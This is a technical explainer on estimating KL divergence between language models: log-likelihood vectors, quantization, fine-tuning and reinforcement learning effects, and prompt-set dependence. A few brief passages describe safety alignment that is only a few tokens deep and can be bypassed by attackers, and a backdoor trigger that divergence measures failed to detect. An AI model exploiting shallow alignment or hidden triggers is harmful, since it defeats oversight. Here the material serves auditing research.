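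Before computing distances, the researchers centre the vectors. They subtract from each model's vector its own average over the texts, then subtract from each text's values their average over the models. The second subtraction puts an "average model" at the origin and does not change any distance. If q_P and q_Q are the centred vectors of models P and Q, and N is the number of texts, then

2 KL(P, Q) ≈ (1/N) Σ [ q_P(x) − q_Q(x) ]², with the sum over the texts x.

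The right-hand side is the squared distance between the two models divided by N. It also equals the variance of the log-ratio L(x) = ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ] over the texts.

Here is the calculation for two models and three short texts, in nats:

| Text | ln P | ln Q | ln P, centred | ln Q, centred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20.0 | −20.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −31.0 | −30.9 | −6.0 | −5.8 | −0.2 |
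| 3 | −24.0 | −23.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Average | −25.0 | −25.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 0.24. Dividing by three texts gives 0.08, and halving that gives a KL of 0.04 nats per text. Subtracting the average over the two models would change the centred vectors to (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) but leave their differences the same. A real estimate needs far more texts, because its random error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

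P predicts these texts better than Q by 0.1 nats on average, but centring removes that advantage. If Q gave every text a log-probability exactly 3 nats lower than P did, the distance between them would be zero.

### Why a variance approximates the KL

KL is an average log-ratio over texts that P generates. Over texts from another source, the average log-ratio only measures which model predicts that source better, and it is zero for two very different models that predict it equally well. The estimate therefore uses a variance instead of an average.

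The link between the variance and KL follows from the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the texts come from Q. The average of P(x)/Q(x) over these texts is the sum of P(x) over all possible texts, which is 1. Since P(x)/Q(x) = e^L, the average of e^L is 1. For small L, e^L is approximately 1 + L + L²/2, and therefore

average of L ≈ −½ × average of L².

Under Q, the average of L is −KL(Q, P), so KL(Q, P) is about half the average of L². Because the average of L is as small as L², the square of that average is negligible, and the average of L² is nearly the same as the variance of L.

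*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* proves the general case, in which the texts come from a third distribution close to both models. The error is of third order in the size of the log-ratios. The estimate is symmetric, which is consistent with the two directions of KL being nearly equal for close models. It remains valid even if a model was trained on some of the texts, as long as all the models are close to the distribution the texts come from.

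The approximation works well in the earlier example, where P has the probabilities (0.6, 0.4) at every position and Q has (0.4, 0.6). If the two tokens are equally frequent in the text, each token's log-ratio is 0.405 or −0.405, and half the variance is 0.082 nats. The true KL is 0.081. Over 100 independent tokens, the estimate is 8.2 nats and the true KL is 8.1. The estimate can therefore be accurate even when the log-ratio of a whole text is large, if each token's contribution is small and independent.

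Half the variance of the log-probability difference is a poor estimate of the KL divergence in the example of the polite opening and the insult. The true KL is 1.06 nats with the fine-tuned model first and 0.105 nats with the base model first. The estimate is 6.1 nats if the tokens come from the fine-tuned model and 0.00007 nats if they come from the base model. An estimate made on a corpus without insults misses almost all of the change.

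Squaring also gives great weight to texts to which one model assigns extremely low probability. To limit this, the researchers raise the lowest 2 percent of all log-probabilities to a common threshold.

They tested a token-level version of the method on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and its chat version. For each text, they summed the exact KL at every position and compared the total with the squared distance between the models' lists of token log-probabilities, finding a correlation of 0.89. They also tested whole-text distances on 287 models that share a tokenizer. Exact KL was too hard to compute for that test, so they compared the distances with estimates from token log-probabilities and found a correlation of 0.90. This second correlation measures how well two approximations agree, and both could still differ from the true KL.

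### Why bits per byte

The method needs only total log-probabilities, so the models can use different tokenizers. Per-token values would not be comparable between tokenizers, so the researchers divide the KL by the texts' average length in bytes, which is the same for every model. The average is 972 bytes, so a KL of 1,000 nats per text is 1.03 nats per byte, or 1.48 bits per byte.

KL(P, Q) is the number of extra bits per byte that a program needs to compress text generated by P if it uses a code that is optimal for Q.

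An apparent re-upload of Llama 3 8B was 0.003 nats per text away from the original, which rounds to 0.000 bits per byte. The Llama 3 derivatives among the ten nearest neighbours of Llama 3 8B were 0.01 to 0.33 bits per byte away, a more than thirtyfold difference. The nearest neighbour of CodeGemma 2B, a small programming model from Google, was a DeepSeek model 2.5 bits per byte away.

### Prompts and responses

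Scoring isolated chunks of text does not show how a chat model answers a request. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) extends the method to fixed pairs of a prompt x and a response y. Each coordinate becomes ln P(y | x), computed with the model's own chat template. If all models receive prompts from the same distribution, the derivation still holds, and half the variance of the log-ratio approximates the response-level KL, averaged over prompts.

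They scored 552 models on 10,000 pairs from the training data of Tulu 3, an open family of chat models. The same coordinates can record how a model's predictions shift when the prompt changes. For a fixed total number of responses, their analysis supports using one response to each of many prompts rather than several responses to fewer prompts.

Oyama and colleagues also compared the distances with Monte Carlo estimates of KL. Eight chat models each wrote one response to each of 10,000 prompts, and every model scored every response. Because the distances are symmetric, the researchers averaged the two directions of the Monte Carlo KL. The rank correlation over the 28 pairs of models was 0.94. With 24 more varied models and 1,000 prompts, it was lower:

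| Pairs among the 24 models | Number of pairs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 276 | 0.83 |
| Same family | 58 | 0.91 |
| Different families | 218 | 0.78 |

The better result within families fits the theory, which requires the models to be close. When the researchers kept the two directions of KL separate, the correlation over all pairs fell to 0.71, because a single symmetric number cannot match both KL values when they differ.

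This is good evidence that the distances put pairs of models in roughly the right order, but the test was easier than normal use because the log-likelihood vectors came from responses that the compared models had written themselves. Normal use relies on the fixed Tulu 3 responses, which may include some that neither model would write. The generation settings also excluded the least probable tokens, so the Monte Carlo values could miss rare behaviours too. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a value of 0.4 bits per byte is really 0.4.

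A further variant subtracts the log-probability that the model gives to the same response after an empty prompt, to separate the model's use of the prompt from its general familiarity with that kind of text. When developers trained SmolLM2 1.7B, a small chat model, on Tulu 3 data, the average remainder rose from 78 to 112 on Tulu 3 pairs and fell from 50 to 47 on pairs from another data set, Infinity-Instruct. But when a Qwen2 model was trained on Infinity-Instruct, its average remainder on that data set rose by only 0.4, so the remainder is not a reliable sign of what a model was trained on.

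### A measured scale

Kishino, Takase and colleagues used the original method, with the same 10,000 texts from the Pile, to find out what values are typical. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* gives these results:

| What differs between the two models | Models compared | KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps, late in training | Pythia, 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters | about 0.01 to 0.05 |
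| Random seed | Pythia, 410 million parameters | about 0.1 |
| Model size | Pythia, 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 66 pairs of a fine-tuned model and its base | 0.40 (median) |
| 8-bit quantization | 50 much-downloaded models | 0.44 (median) |
| 4-bit quantization | the same 50 models | 0.49 (median) |
| Random pair of the same type | such as two Llama 2 models | 0.95 (median) |
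| Random pair from all types | such as Llama 2 and Mistral | 2.2 (median) |

Pythia is a set of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained for studies of this kind. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. Kishino and colleagues had nine extra seeds of the 410-million-parameter model but left out seeds 3 and 4. Training loss jumped suddenly in both runs, and both models were much further from the others than the others were from each other. The value of 0.1 therefore describes runs that went normally.

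Most of the order is as expected, but quantization surprisingly changes a model slightly more than fine-tuning does on this scale. Quantization stores a model's weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers to save memory, and developers use it because it usually reduces quality only a little.

### Why does quantization score as high as fine-tuning?

The estimated KL of 0.44 bits per byte for 8-bit quantization is probably too high. Kishino and colleagues put the entropy of the texts at about 0.71 bits per byte. If the estimate were correct and the original model's own text had a similar entropy, a code based on the quantized model would need 0.71 + 0.44 = 1.15 bits per byte for that text, 62 percent more than a code based on the original model. Such a loss would be hard to overlook in use.

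The variance can overstate KL when one model does better on some kinds of text and worse on others. A value of 0.44 bits per byte is 297 nats per text, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 24 nats in the log-ratio. An average text has a total log-probability of around −480 nats, so a variation of 5 percent is enough to produce this value.

The error can be large. Suppose half the texts are code and half are prose, each 250 tokens long. P predicts code perfectly and Q predicts prose perfectly, and each model loses 0.1 nats per token on the other kind of text. The true KL is about 25 nats per text, or 0.04 bits per byte. But the log-ratios centre on +25 for code and −25 for prose, and this spread alone adds 25²/2, or about 312 nats, to the estimate. That is roughly 0.5 bits per byte.

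Oyama and colleagues derive the same extra term for prompts. It equals the variance, across prompts, of each prompt's average log-ratio. In theory the term becomes negligible as two models become more similar, but they warn that it can alter distances between less similar models. Subtracting each prompt's average from its log-ratios would remove the term, but this requires at least two responses per prompt.

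The direction of the changes suggests that something like this happens in quantization. Kishino and colleagues subtracted each model's vector before 8-bit quantization from its vector afterwards and compared these differences between models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.98 among eight Llama 2 models, 0.91 among seven Llama 3 models, 0.96 among nine Mistral models and 0.67 among nine models chosen regardless of type. Independent rounding errors would not be this similar, so quantization apparently makes the same texts more or less likely in model after model.

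The small gap between the 8-bit and 4-bit medians also suggests that part of the measured change may come from something both procedures share, such as the software or a group of unusual texts. Rounding to 4 bits is much coarser, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and an 8-bit number can take 256, yet the median rises only from 0.44 to 0.49.

Unusual texts mattered in the Pythia comparisons. The researchers removed 300 of the 10,000 texts because their log-probabilities jumped erratically during training. The worst was a meaningless repeated string of digits and letters. If quantization changed the log-probabilities of only 300 such texts, by 140 nats each, that alone would bring the estimated divergence to 0.42 bits per byte.

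The value for fine-tuning may also be low because the texts are raw chunks of documents without a chat template, while much fine-tuning changes how a model answers requests. Fine-tuning could give a model a new personality in conversation but barely change its predictions on scientific papers and code.

None of these explanations is established. Because a quantized model keeps its tokenizer, it would be simple to average the exact per-token KL between the original and the quantized model over the same texts, which would show how much of the 0.44 is real. Until that is done, the value is weak evidence that quantization changes a model as much as fine-tuning does.

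### Can the approximation hold above the entropy of the text?

KL is unbounded, so it can exceed the entropy of the text and even the 8 bits in a byte. The problem is the approximation, which assumes that both models are close to the distribution that generated the texts.

The median divergence between random models, 2.2 bits per byte, is about three times the estimated entropy of 0.71. If this is the true divergence, and text from one model also has an entropy of about 0.71, then encoding that text with a code based on the other model would take 2.9 bits per byte, four times the optimum. The formula assumes that the models are close to the source of the texts, and a model that predicts ordinary text this badly is not. Some pairs may really be this far apart, such as a programming model and a Korean model, but then the formula is not guaranteed to give the right value. The median of 0.95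 between models of the same type has the same problem to a lesser degree.

The Monte Carlo comparison suggests that the divergences keep the same order, though less reliably across families. We can reasonably conclude that two random models differ more than a fine-tuned model and its base, but not that they differ 5.5 times as much, the ratio of 2.2 to 0.40.

### Differences between seeds, token by token

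In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measure the effect of the seed without this approximation. They compute the exact KL between next-token distributions at 4,662 positions in Pile texts, for Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and five seeds per size.

The divergence between seeds falls, rises, and then falls again during training. For about the first 16 steps, all models stay near the uniform distribution. They then quickly become more alike until step 256, because they all learn how frequent each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they start to use the context, each in its own way, and the divergence rises sharply. After that it falls slowly, though faster in larger models. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they began.

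Throughout this time the models' predictions of real text keep improving, so two models can become less alike without either getting worse.

The divergence also depends on the kind of token that comes next. Models trained from different seeds diverge little when that token is frequent, easy to predict, or a function word such as "the". They diverge more when it is a noun, verb or adjective. For rare tokens, the divergence is higher after training than before.

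Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. At 410 million parameters, seed 3 is one of the two runs that Kishino and colleagues excluded as abnormal. It may have raised the average for that size, since it is in four of the ten pairs of runs.

### Setting a baseline

No published value works as a general threshold for a large divergence. The figure of 0.1 bits per byte applies to small models trained from scratch and to whole texts from the Pile. Fine-tuned versions of one base model start from identical weights, so changing the seed during fine-tuning will probably make them diverge by less. Units can also cause confusion, since 0.1 bits per byte is 0.28 nats per token at 4 bytes per token, a common ratio for English.

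The most useful comparison for a divergence is a baseline measured on one's own models. For a model fine-tuned on harmful data, the baseline is the divergence between several repeats of the same fine-tuning, each with a different seed. The baseline must use the same prompts, source of responses, chat template, temperature and formula as the main comparison. For example, prompts full of names and rare words will produce a higher divergence between seeds than simple sentences will.

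Repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds shows how much of the divergence is due to chance, but not whether the content of the data matters. Almost any fine-tuning moves a model away from its base, so a second group of models, fine-tuned on harmless data of the same size and format, serves as a control. If the harmful and harmless models are equally far from the base, the distance alone is not evidence of a harmful change.

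With several runs in each group, a researcher can also separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed. Let B be the average squared distance between a harmful and a harmless run, and let W₁ and W₂ be the average squared distances between runs within each group. The squared distance between the centres of the two groups is then estimated by

B − ½(W₁ + W₂).

For example, if B corresponds to 0.060 bits per byte and the two groups have internal divergences of 0.020 and 0.030, the data account for 0.035 and the seeds for the other 0.025. The formula is exact, on average, for squared distances between log-likelihood vectors, and it holds approximately for KL when the models are close.

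How strong the conclusion can be depends on the number of runs, not the number of pairs. Three runs in each group give nine pairs between the groups, but only ten ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three. Even if the true division shows the largest difference, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. With four runs in each group there are 35 divisions, and the probability falls to about 3 percent.

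Repeating the training is often impossible for models downloaded from the internet. The best substitute is to use other versions of the same base model that were fine-tuned for unrelated, harmless purposes. Their divergences from the base show how much ordinary fine-tuning changes the outputs on the chosen prompts. Comparing the base model with a second copy of itself, loaded and run separately, also helps because any divergence between them comes from the software or the numerical precision.

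## Where in a response do fine-tuned models differ?

An average divergence doesn't show whether two models differ slightly at every token or strongly at a few. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens. One fine-tuned model has a JS divergence of 0.005 nats from its base at every position, and another has 0.25 nats at 20 positions and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.005 nats. In a choice between two tokens, 0.005 nats is roughly the difference between giving a token 45 percent and 55 percent, which a reader would hardly notice. A divergence of 0.25 nats is roughly the difference between 16 percent and 84 percent, and 20 such changes can substantially change what the response says.

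Measurements on real models look more like the concentrated case, but how concentrated the changes are depends on the training method.

### Alignment tuning and style

The best-known early evidence concerns alignment tuning, the training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they checked how the base model ranked that token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked it first at 77.7 percent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 percent. Lin and colleagues call a position shifted if the base model ranks the token below third. They report that 5 to 7 percent of positions were shifted in three pairs of models, slightly less than the 7.8 percent implied by the Llama figures.

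The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Tokens that conveyed facts mostly did not shift. In one example, the answer was "Chihuahua", which the base model also ranked first. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment tuning mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pre-training.

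The ranks only partly support this, because the base model's predictions were conditioned on the chat model's text. When it predicted "Chihuahua", its context already included the opening of a helpful answer, which it might not have generated itself. Ranks also don't measure probabilities, so the choice between the polite opening and the insult would count as an unshifted position.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), a later study of chat models, also found that the shifts were mostly stylistic and that alignment had most of its effect in the first positions of a response. For example, opening with "To find" leads a model into a step-by-step answer.

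### Does the difference fade along the response?

Lin and colleagues found that KL fell as the response went on. From about the fifth token, the chat model's token ranked, on average, higher than fifth in the base model's predictions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the KL between safety-trained and unaligned models was also largely in the first few tokens. Making an unaligned model more likely to begin with a refusal made it nearly as safe as an aligned model. The paper links this pattern to a weakness, since an attacker who gets past those tokens meets little further resistance.

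Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, behave differently. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters solve problems and measured how often smaller models would have ranked a different token first. The mismatch with a base model and an ordinary chat model, both with 1.5 billion parameters, fell to about 20 percent early in the response, then rose again and stayed near 30 percent. Size alone can't explain this result, because a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters showed little mismatch throughout.

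The mismatches clustered at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Within a sentence, the mismatch rate dropped from about 40 to 15 percent over the first several tokens. A long chain of thought therefore has many places where a new direction can start, and a measurement that covers only the beginning of the response misses most of them.

Safety training can also produce differences that last throughout a response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about whether a request is safe, and measures KL from the base model at each position. KL stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. The method is designed to produce this pattern, so the result doesn't describe safety training in general, but it shows that fine-tuning doesn't always concentrate differences early in the response.

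### Reinforcement learning changes few positions

*Sparse but Critical* studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes solutions to problems and receives a reward when a program confirms that the answer is correct. The paper compares its main base model, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B, with two trained versions, called SimpleRL and DAPO after their training recipes. DAPO constrains the model less than SimpleRL does, because it lets a token's probability rise further in one update and has no penalty for moving away from the base model.

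On solutions to the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, JS was near zero at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO. Divergence was similarly sparse for other models, including one from Mistral, and on a set of science questions. Average divergence was highest at the start of the response, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses were much less regular, with isolated peaks throughout.

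The tokens at high-divergence positions (JS above 0.1) included function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations. Numerals and operators dominated where JS was below 0.01. Such lists are a poor guide to where models differ, because common words appear often in any list of this kind. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but JS was low at most of its occurrences.

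Even at positions where the divergence was high, the training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. The trained model's top token was among the base model's three most likely at over 80 percent of these positions for DAPO and over 90 percent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of DAPO's top tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Reinforcement learning on mathematics is therefore quite unlike the insult example, in which fine-tuning made a one-in-a-million token common.

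### Swapping tokens between models

To find out whether these few positions matter, *Sparse but Critical* mixes the two models. The base model writes a solution, but wherever JS exceeds a threshold, the trained model chooses the token. After a set number of such swaps, the base model finishes alone. A reverse experiment inserts the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions. The table shows how many tokens had to change, leaving out swaps in which both models chose the same token:

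| Test | Training | Writer | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
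| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |

In each case, swapping a tenth of the tokens or less was enough to gain or lose the whole benefit of training. Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a human reader. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so the benefit doesn't depend on any single token.

If the trained model chooses the token wherever KL exceeds a value ε, then by the chain rule the mixed text's response-level KL from the trained model is at most ε times the expected number of remaining positions. Enough swaps must therefore make the mixture behave much like the trained model, so the informative result is how few were needed.

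The paper also reports that swapping tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two models usually agree at a random position, so most random swaps leave the token unchanged but still count as swaps. A stricter test would compare equal numbers of changed tokens.

The first few swaps had a measurable effect even though one model wrote the rest of the response, because a small change at the start can redirect the solution. The swaps always ran from the beginning of the response onwards, so the experiment shows that a few early changes matter, but not whether they matter more than the same number of late ones.

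Jacob and Santiago give a small example of the same mechanism in a short research project on Google's Gemma 2 2B. At one position in its reply to an inappropriate request, the chat model wrote "you", where the base model assigned 99 percent probability to an opening quotation mark. The base model translated the phrase in question in 92 percent of its continuations from the quotation mark and 71 percent of those from "you", so changing this one word moved it part of the way towards a refusal.

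### Supervised fine-tuning changes more

*Sparse but Critical* also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 example solutions. JS divergence from the base model was higher throughout the response, though still highest near the start, and more of the tokens the fine-tuned model favoured had been improbable in the base model. This comparison changes the training data as well as the method.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, kept the questions the same. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems, either by supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a larger model or by reinforcement learning with only the correct answers. KL from the base was as follows:

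| Test prompts | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.283 | 0.019 |

The gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning was widest on prompts unrelated to mathematics, where supervised fine-tuning produced about 15 times as much divergence. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning also shifted many words irrelevant to the task. *SRFT* (2025) and *The Imitation Game* (2026) also found much smaller token-level changes after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

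The cause may be the training text rather than the algorithm. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model wrote, which are already probable under the base model, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate text from another source. None of these comparisons fully separates the two explanations. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions would be a useful control.

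### The first token of a factual answer

The amount and kind of data matter too. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on factual questions from the ENTITYQUESTIONS data set. Before fine-tuning, the researchers tested how often each model could already complete each fact correctly, using several phrasings and ten sampled answers per prompt. They sorted the facts into five groups by this rate, from never to more than three quarters of the time.

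The paper reports KL for LLaMA-3-8B on the first token of answers to questions that the pre-trained model could already answer reliably. For every group of training facts, KL fell between 60 and 240 examples, then rose with more data. The researchers attribute the high initial value to unstable training on very few examples. The later increase was greatest for models trained on facts that LLaMA-3-8B had rarely or never completed correctly.

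Models with higher KL had lower accuracy. After fine-tuning on 1,920 examples of facts it had never got right, LLaMA-3-8B answered 83.5 percent of the well-known test questions correctly, compared with 93.2 percent after fine-tuning on the same number of well-known facts. This correlation doesn't show that the excess change did harm, but another experiment suggests that it did. Restoring the 20 percent of weights that had changed most to their original values raised the average accuracy of the model trained on unknown facts by almost 10 percentage points on the training topics.

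These KL values leave out much of the change in style, because the calculation rescales both distributions over the fine-tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens. For example, a pre-trained model might give "the" a probability of 0.6, "Paris" 0.38 and "Lyon" 0.02. If fine-tuning removes "the" and leaves "Paris" at 0.95 and "Lyon" at 0.05, the full KL is 0.92 nats, but the rescaled KL is zero if "the" is not among the ten tokens. The rescaling is sensible for a study of knowledge, since the relative odds of the two cities haven't changed. However, the values can't be compared with KL over the full vocabulary, and the ten tokens are chosen separately for each fine-tuned model.

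### What to report besides the mean

Quantiles and the share of positions above a threshold distinguish the two imaginary models from the start of this section, which have the same mean:

| Change from the base model | Mean JS | Median | 99th percentile | Share above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, at every position | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0% |
| Strong, at 20 of 1,000 positions | 0.005 | 0 | 0.25 | 2% |

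Reporting both the number of changed positions and the size of the changes is useful because the two can move in opposite directions. *Sparse but Critical* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either a looser or a tighter limit on how far a token's probability could rise in one update. The tighter limit changed fewer positions but produced higher JS values at the most affected ones. During DAPO training, the 95th and 99th percentiles of JS values grew faster than the lower percentiles, which a mean alone would not show.

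Any threshold is arbitrary, so it is better to give the share for several. In a choice between two tokens, a JS of 0.01 nats corresponds to one token's probability changing from about 43 to 57 percent, and 0.1 nats to a change from about 28 to 72 percent. A high threshold can miss a rare new behaviour such as the insult (JS 0.036), so an audit should also list the positions with the highest KL(fine-tuned, base).

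The divergence over the first few tokens is worth reporting separately from the average over the whole response. All later tokens depend on these first few, but in a 500-token response the first five are only 1 percent of the tokens averaged. A plot of divergence against token position shows how quickly the difference fades. Only long responses reach position 400, so a rise there may reflect the kind of prompt that produces long answers rather than an effect of position.

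The effects of position and wording are also easy to confuse, since words such as "Sorry" usually come first. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates them by subtracting the average KL at the positions where a token occurs from that token's own average KL. If "Sorry" averages 2.0 nats at positions that average 1.6, the word accounts for the remaining 0.4. The method fails when one word dominates a position. If nearly every response begins with "Sorry", the average for the first position nearly equals the average for "Sorry", so the difference is close to zero however much fine-tuning changed that word.

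## How much does the result depend on the choice of prompts?

A divergence averaged over a prompt set describes two models on one distribution of prompts. Let π(x) be the probability of drawing the prompt x, and D(x) the divergence between the two models on that prompt. The average then estimates

D = Σ π(x) · D(x), with the sum over all possible prompts.

Changing π can change D while both models stay the same. Oyama and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining KL relative to a reference prompt distribution, which is the same for every model. Prompts that this distribution never produces don't affect D. If fine-tuning mainly changed a model's replies in Portuguese, an English prompt set could give a divergence close to zero.

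### Two models with the same mean

A fine-tuned model might differ from its base mainly on questions about medicines. In a set of 1,000 prompts, its JS divergence from the base might be 0.5 nats on each of the ten prompts about medicines and 0.001 nats on each of the other 990. The mean would be (10 × 0.5 + 990 × 0.001) / 1,000, or about 0.006 nats. A second fine-tuned model with a divergence of 0.006 nats on every prompt would have practically the same mean, though it has hardly changed on any of them. The first model answers questions about medicines very differently from its base, because 0.5 nats is close to the maximum JS divergence of 0.693 nats.

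A small sample can miss the medical model's change. If one request in a hundred concerns medicines, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them, and the mean divergence is then 0.001. With one such prompt the mean is 0.006, and with two it is 0.011. Bootstrapping a sample that contains none does not reveal the omission, because resampling prompts that all score 0.001 produces an interval of zero width. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one prompt of a given kind, a researcher needs about 3/f prompts, where f is that kind's share of all prompts. This is about 300 prompts for a share of 1 in 100 and 3,000 for 1 in 1,000.

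An average over ordinary prompts misses behaviour that only a rare input triggers. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compared one model's first-token distributions on prompts with and without a hidden trigger. The KL divergence mostly reflected whether the replies opened with "Sorry" and did not reliably indicate the trigger.

### Drawing new prompts from the same source

If the texts come from the same source and the sample is large, the result changes little. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* drew a new sample of 10,000 texts from the Pile and recomputed the divergences between all post-warm-up checkpoints (versions saved during training) of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The correlation between the old and new values was 0.99.

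Some pairs of checkpoints are much further apart than others on almost any texts, which makes a correlation this high easier to reach. A correlation also doesn't show whether the values themselves agree. The standard errors in the same paper are more informative. With 10,000 texts, they were about 2 percent of the average divergence between seeds and about 3.5 percent of the divergence between the smallest and largest Pythia models. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of texts, so 3.5 percent would become about 11 percent with 1,000 texts and 35 percent with 100.

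A few texts can dominate the divergence even in a large sample. Kishino and colleagues recomputed the divergences in their Pythia comparisons after removing between 10 and 1,000 of the most erratic texts, to decide how many to leave out. The values kept changing until about 300 texts, or 3 percent of the sample, were removed.

A formula from Oyama and colleagues shows how much more an extra prompt helps than an extra response to the same prompt. For N prompts with M responses each, the sampling variance of their squared distance (before centring) is

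variance = V_between / N + V_within / (N · M).

V_between measures how much the expected squared log-ratio differs from prompt to prompt, and V_within measures how much the squared log-ratio varies among responses to one prompt. Suppose both equal 1 and we have enough computing time for 10,000 responses. If we sample one response to each of 10,000 prompts, the variance of the estimate is 0.0002, but if we sample ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts, it is 0.0011, or 5.5 times as much.

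### Changing the kind of prompt

Kishino and colleagues did not test texts from other domains, and there is no reason to expect the same stability there. If a tenth of the prompts were about medicines, the medical model would score 0.051 nats instead of 0.006.

The mix of prompts can also change which of two models is closer to the base. Suppose model A differs from the base by 0.02 nats on conversation and 0.10 nats on programming, while model B differs by 0.05 nats on both. A is closer on average if programming makes up less than 37.5 percent of the prompts, and B is closer if it makes up more.

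Measured divergence can differ greatly between domains. Huan and colleagues measured KL divergence from the base model on mathematics problems and instruction-following prompts. It was more than four times as high on the mathematics problems after reinforcement learning, but only 1.3 times as high after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison between the two training methods therefore depends heavily on the prompt set.

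Oyama and colleagues give further evidence from two collections of prompts and responses, Tulu 3 and Infinity-Instruct. The table shows the average log-probability, in nats per response, before and after training:

| Model before training | Training data | On Tulu 3 | On Infinity-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Tulu 3 | −246.4 → −138.0 | −86.3 → −120.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Tulu 3 | −188.5 → −145.2 | −54.6 → −64.5 |
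| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B | Tulu 3 preference data | −125.7 → −149.7 | −85.0 → −117.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | Infinity-Instruct | −195.6 → −190.5 | −60.7 → −55.3 |

Training made SmolLM2 better at predicting Tulu 3 responses, where the negative log-probability fell by 44 percent, and worse at predicting Infinity-Instruct responses, where it rose by 40 percent. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern, but the other two models did not, so a match between training data and test data doesn't always raise the average log-probability. These averages aren't divergences, and centring the log-likelihood vectors removes them, but they show that both the size and the direction of a change can depend on the texts.

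Switching between similar collections may matter less. Oyama and colleagues used log-likelihood vectors to predict the scores of 100 models on five benchmarks. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.83 with vectors from Tulu 3, 0.82 with Infinity-Instruct and 0.77 with UltraChat, another collection of chatbot conversations. But all three consist of instructions and replies, and similar correlations don't guarantee similar distances between models. A stricter test would compute the divergences for the same pairs of models on conversation, computer code and scientific text, then compare both the values and the rankings.

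### Rewording the same prompt

The wording of a prompt matters even when its topic stays the same. Oyama and colleagues edited the prompts in 10,000 prompt-response pairs from Tulu 3 and left the responses unchanged. They added the line "Let's think step by step.", repeated the whole prompt, or did both. For each of 552 models, they calculated the shift, which is the log-likelihood vector after the edit minus the vector before it.

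On a two-dimensional plot, each edit moved the models in a broadly similar direction. The plot somewhat exaggerates the similarity, because the researchers chose its plane to contain the average shifts and it doesn't show movement outside that plane.

The two shifts nearly add up. If v_step is the shift from the added line and v_repeat the shift from the repetition, then

v_both ≈ v_step + v_repeat.

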